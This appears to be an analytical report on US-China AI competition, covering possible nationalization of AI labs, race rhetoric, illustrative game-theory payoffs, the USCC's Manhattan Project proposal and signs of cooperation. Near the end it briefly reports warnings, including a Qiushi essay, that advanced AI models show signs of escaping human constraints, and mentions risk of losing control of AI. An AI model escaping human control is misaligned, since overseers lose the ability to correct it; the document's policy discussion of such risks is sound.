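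It is less clear whether the US government would take control of AI companies than whether it could. In the summer of 2025, the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so at that point it was paying for what it wanted. In August 2025, the government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. The blogger thezvi argued in *AI #132 Part 2* that the Intel deal proved the government can suddenly break norms and take things, whatever it has promised. He asked why anyone would trust it not to nationalize AI companies once progress became very fast. The deal is weaker evidence than he suggests, because Intel's management agreed to it and a 10% stake is far short of control.

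People in the industry now discuss nationalization openly. According to Futurism, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, doesn't think it is "super likely on the current trajectory", and the journalist Kevin Roose worries about an "early dress rehearsal" for it. In August 2026 an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, proposed it because investors might decide that the companies will never earn enough, and many people would miss their products if they collapsed. Sourbut's crux doesn't cover this kind of takeover, only those for destructive ends.

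Neither Sourbut nor the commenter who brought up the atomic bomb considered a middle way. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the gap between corporate and state control "narrows sharply" once companies treat their best models as high-risk and release them only with monitoring and to trusted users. A government may then get much of the control it wants while the owners keep their shares.

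### Beijing and the companies that buy chips

China's chip funds show that the state was never as passive as Sourbut's original claim implied. In 2025 it also began to tell companies which chips not to buy. The Financial Times reported in September that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The state was directing private firms, much as Millwood expected.

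The companies wanted the American chips and a part of the government stopped them, which is also the reverse of what CAIS had described two years earlier. Meanwhile, Chinese universities were still buying restricted chips. "China wants Nvidia's chips" would therefore be true of the companies and the universities but false of the regulator.

### Naming the actor without the premise

Sourbut's advice to name the actor does not depend on his claim about governments, and it is more useful now that governments do more in AI. When only companies mattered, readers could often guess that "the US" in a sentence about AI meant Google or OpenAI. Today it might mean the Commerce Department, the Pentagon, Nvidia or Anthropic, some of which were in open conflict in June 2026.

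A country's name is now more often the right subject for a sentence about AI development. For example, "The US restricted access to Claude Mythos 5" accurately describes something a government did. A writer following Sourbut's rule in 2023 would mostly have replaced country names with company names, but in 2026 would quite often keep them or name a ministry instead.

Two of his stronger statements depend on the premise. He told Clare that phrases such as "US leading in AI" were "almost nonsense", but they make more sense when a government can decide who may use the leading models. He also thought that governments could defuse a race together, partly because he saw them as outside it, which they no longer are. But a government that can get a model switched off at short notice has more power to enforce a pause, if it wants one, than Sourbut could have pointed to in 2023.

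## Whether race talk helps to create a race

Part of Sourbut's complaint was that some claims about China were false, which would stand even if race talk had no effect on anyone. But he also thought such talk did harm, and in his later review he called us-against-them rhetoric "self-reinforcing". Another LessWrong reviewer took this to be the main point, and summed the post up as a warning not to "fan the flames" of a race by suggesting that it had already begun or was inevitable. The reviewer had noticed a recent rise in talk of the US against China, and wanted to credit Sourbut for objecting beforehand.

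Sourbut objected early, but he could have foreseen the trend and still been wrong about what drives it. For careless wording to help create a race, readers who repeatedly see "China" described as a single rival must become more suspicious of Chinese intentions. Some of those readers, or people who listen to them, must set policy. Those policymakers must then do something that Chinese officials notice and respond to by racing themselves. Sourbut asserted the first step and left the others mostly implicit.

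Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh raised this worry before Sourbut did. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), they discussed the risks of both race talk and an actual race, including cut corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They also acknowledged that the talk reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and the Chinese government had announced ambitious goals.

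Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, describes the later steps in more detail. American AI companies tell Washington that whoever leads in AI will dominate everyone else for good. Chinese leaders hear this too, and if they believe it, they have reason to catch up by any means or, if they can't, to stop everyone, perhaps by disrupting chip production in Taiwan. Either response would confirm American fears. As evidence that the cycle has begun, Werner cites Chinese limits on exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and a $47.5 billion chip fund announced in May 2024. But both came after the American export controls, and the Chinese state had been setting up chip funds for years before that. They are better evidence that Beijing reacts to losing access to chips than to what Americans say.

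### When talk can change the choice

Whether talk matters depends on what each side wants. Suppose two governments each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, between racing to build superintelligent AI and holding back. The payoffs in the table are illustrative and were invented for this report.

| One government's choice | Its payoff if the other holds back | Its payoff if the other races |
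|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will hold back only if it expects the other to do the same. If *p* is the probability that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better when 4*p* is more than 2 + *p*, which means *p* is above 2/3.

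A government that puts *p* at 0.8 holds back, because it expects 3.2 from restraint and 2.8 from racing. If race talk lowers its estimate to 0.6, it expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing, so it races, even though the other side has not changed. The other government may see this and lower its own estimate. Talk can therefore be self-fulfilling, but only when the estimate is near the threshold. A fall from 0.95 to 0.75 would not change the government's choice, and a government that put *p* at 0.5 would already be racing.

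If the payoff from racing alone is 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* whatever *p* is. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and if the game is played only once, talk about the other side's intentions doesn't change which choice is better. The critic who told Sourbut that every great power would nationalize its AI companies was in effect describing this game. Much of the disagreement about race talk is over the payoff from racing alone, which Sourbut would have put much lower because he thought the winner of a race to uncontrollable AI gets nothing worth having.

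In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin, who spent 35 years in the technology business in the US and China, argues that Washington is playing the wrong game. He thinks the commercial contest is closer to a stag hunt and the security contest closer to a prisoner's dilemma, and that both are repeated. His stag hunt analogy is odd, because he identifies the stag with the superintelligence that is supposed to give one country permanent dominance, and two countries can't share that dominance.

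He is right that repetition matters, though. In the version where racing alone has a payoff of 5, if each side responds to a broken truce by racing in every later round, a government that breaks the truce gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in each round after that. Keeping the truce is the better choice if the government values each round at least a third as much as the one before. Expectations and talk then matter again. But each side must be able to see what the other is doing, and there must be a next round. A government won't expect a next round if it thinks the first superintelligence will settle the contest forever.

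### The Manhattan Project recommendation

Race talk became a formal proposal to Congress in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body, used its annual report to recommend a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of that report, states that whichever country secures a lead in key technologies "will tip the balance of power in its favor".

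The journalist Garrison Lovely looked through the report for evidence that China was racing to AGI and found none. Its almost 800 pages mentioned AGI only a few times, always in passages that recommended an American race. Yet one of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely pointed out that the Chinese government's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 set a target of 1 trillion yuan for the size of the industry, which looks like ordinary industrial policy. He also found basic errors, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. He was reminded of the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in nuclear missiles. It turned out to have four intercontinental missiles, while the US had dozens.

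A commenter who agreed with Lovely's main point objected that we can learn little from a 2017 plan about what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024, and that mistakes about product names have no bearing on whether AGI is close. Both objections seem right. Lovely answered that the Commission's failure to produce evidence was itself "pretty convincing evidence". It is only weak evidence, because a secret programme wouldn't show up in a public report.

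The commissioners later defended the proposal on different grounds. Michael Kuiken, who had put the idea to his colleagues, told Axios (2025) that the US should assume Chinese progress could surprise it at any time, and shouldn't wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was ahead. His position is coherent, but hardly any evidence about China could count against it. In the terms of the example, Kuiken assumes a low *p* and acts on it. If officials in Beijing reason the same way about Washington, both governments race, and each makes the other's assumption true. When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one. He acknowledged risks but offered no plan for them.

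Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, asked what the US would do after winning an AI race, in a comment that Larks (2024) copied to the EA Forum as *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*. The comment draws on the physicist Steve Hsu, who had recently visited Beijing. On Gwern's reading of Hsu, Chinese leaders weren't spending heavily on AGI because they were confident that they could copy any American breakthrough within a few years and then win on cost. The US would therefore probably build AGI first, but its success would show that AGI was possible and push China into a crash programme. Gwern wanted race advocates to say whether they would use a lead of a year or two to sabotage Chinese projects, bomb them, sell China a licence, or just enjoy the economic growth until China caught up. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern adds that the leaders of the Manhattan Project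 should have asked themselves the same question when they learned that Germany and Japan had no serious rival project.

In the account of China, the claim that "There is no race" was too strong. Another forum user, 1a3orn, called the account a "somewhat lossy reflection" of Hsu and quoted the transcript, in which Hsu describes national plans to build data centres, make the chips for them and keep up with AI. Hsu then said himself that Chinese government and industry plan together to stay at the frontier, including on AGI. These plans don't show that China is trying to be first. But if China is close behind, the American lead is shorter, which makes Gwern's question harder to answer.

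The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes a different contest, in which China's advantage lies in its factories, where companies that use AI collect data that foreign competitors can't get. The paper warns that controls on chips for training AI may not prevent this. A crash programme to build AGI first wouldn't obviously prevent it either.

The Trump administration had meanwhile adopted the language of a race. Its AI Action Plan, quoted in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), calls it "imperative" that America and its allies win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum didn't think a race to AGI was under way. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) likewise find little sign of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They note that even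 the US government hasn't consistently behaved as if it were racing, since it let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. But they warn that Chinese leaders may feel compelled to race if the idea that one is under way takes hold.

### Who spread race talk

AI companies and their investors did far more to spread race talk than any safety newsletter. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer traces the habit back to 2017, when Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep pace. An official who looked into the claim concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2024 a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned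 that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". Industry witnesses also often appealed to rivalry between countries in the congressional hearings of 2023 and 2024, according to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026).

These people had money at stake, but that doesn't make them wrong. Their critics are also less independent of one another than they look, because the work of one scholar, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, appears in four places. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his judgement that the story of a US-China race for dominance began as "a fiction" and largely remains one. He also co-wrote the 2018 paper on race rhetoric and the study behind Transformer's article, and Rendall and colleagues rely on him for the claim that mostly American actors built the story.

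People who worried about AI catastrophe contributed too. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with such risks, funded two of the research centres whose ideas appear to have shaped the Biden administration's policy on chips and China. (The foundation is now called Coefficient Giving and is Transformer's main funder.) Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI because its pace alarmed them, has called for tighter chip controls so that China doesn't build powerful AI first.

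In May 2026 Anthropic published a paper with two scenarios for 2028. In one the US has a commanding lead, and in the other China is level and authoritarian governments set the terms. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, attacked the paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He called this a false choice, since no AI is purely American or purely Chinese. The American startup Perplexity, for instance, offers its subscribers a Chinese model. He also argued that armies and economies take decades to absorb a technology such as electricity, so a short lead in AI models would matter less than Anthropic supposes. A reader replied that Ding wasn't taking seriously the chance that AI would soon speed up its own development. That neglect is the weakest part of his case, and Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of such a speed-up may already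 be visible in the work of AI coding agents. His point about the false choice doesn't depend on how fast AI improves, though.

By Sourbut's standard, CAIS's record since 2023 is better than Anthropic's. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Wang and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, the three warn that officials afraid of falling behind might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI, and they compare such a race to "global Russian roulette". That warning is consistent with CAIS's promise not to recommend racing with China. It is still strange that Wang co-wrote the document in the same year as his advertisement.

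None of this isolates the effect of safety groups' wording. If CAIS had never written about China, Wang would presumably still have bought his advertisement and the Commission would still have made its recommendation. The funding and the chip policy probably mattered more than any phrase. Hsu, for example, said that American chip controls had pulled Chinese industry together. The closest thing to direct evidence about wording comes from a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said that the Action Plan's opening line about a race for "global dominance" made life very hard for people in China who argue for safety measures. But that was one person's remark about an official document, and few people in Beijing are likely to have read the *AI Safety Newsletter*.

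The first step of Sourbut's argument would be easy to test, though nobody in this debate seems to have tried. A researcher could show some readers CAIS's original paragraph and others the corrected one, then ask both groups how likely the Chinese government would be to keep an agreement on AI.

### The case that the competition is real

Some writers think the competition is real enough that playing it down misleads people. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Graylin, who wants less confrontation, estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from more than a year to two or three months. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* agreed that people had wrongly thought Chinese AI too far behind to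 matter. Anyone who got that idea from safety writers would have underestimated how much a long pause depends on China. The commenter added that this doesn't show China would refuse to join one.

The payoff example partly supports these critics, because reassuring talk can also do damage. Suppose the true chance that the other side holds back is 0.5, but hopeful coverage leads a government to believe it is 0.8. The government holds back and gets an average payoff of 2, when racing would have averaged 2.5. The example is therefore an argument for accurate talk, and against Sourbut's advice to lean towards cooperation if that means leaving out bad news.

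An accurate account would still differ a good deal from the Commission's. Chinese and American companies compete, and the Chinese government wants its industry to keep up. There is much less evidence that it is racing to build superintelligence first. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, is mostly about getting industries to use the technology and, according to Transformer, doesn't mention AGI. The March 2026 five-year plan has only a cautious line about exploring paths to general AI. The government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a state project to build AGI would require.

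### Signs of cooperation

Sourbut's review lists reasons for hope, including the Bletchley Declaration of late 2023, official talks between the US and China, unofficial talks in Thailand and the UK, and scientists' meetings on AI safety in Venice and Beijing. Signing a declaration is easy for a government, so this shouldn't raise anyone's estimate of *p* very far. But the US and China signed at Bletchley only weeks after Washington had tightened its chip rules. Hostile measures evidently don't rule out cooperation, which supports Sourbut's hopes but also casts doubt on the idea that a few hostile phrases could rule it out.

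The record since then is mixed. In 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official discussions about AI, but in June Ferguson saw little sign of an arms control agreement. In late November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, which the UK wants to pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027. His office said it would cover human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks.

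An essay published the same month in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, may be more significant. It warned that advanced AI models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay doesn't commit the government to anything, and a government that fears losing control of AI may still fear losing to a rival more. But if Chinese leaders share the essay's view, they have less to gain from racing alone, which makes it more likely that American promises of restraint could change what they do.
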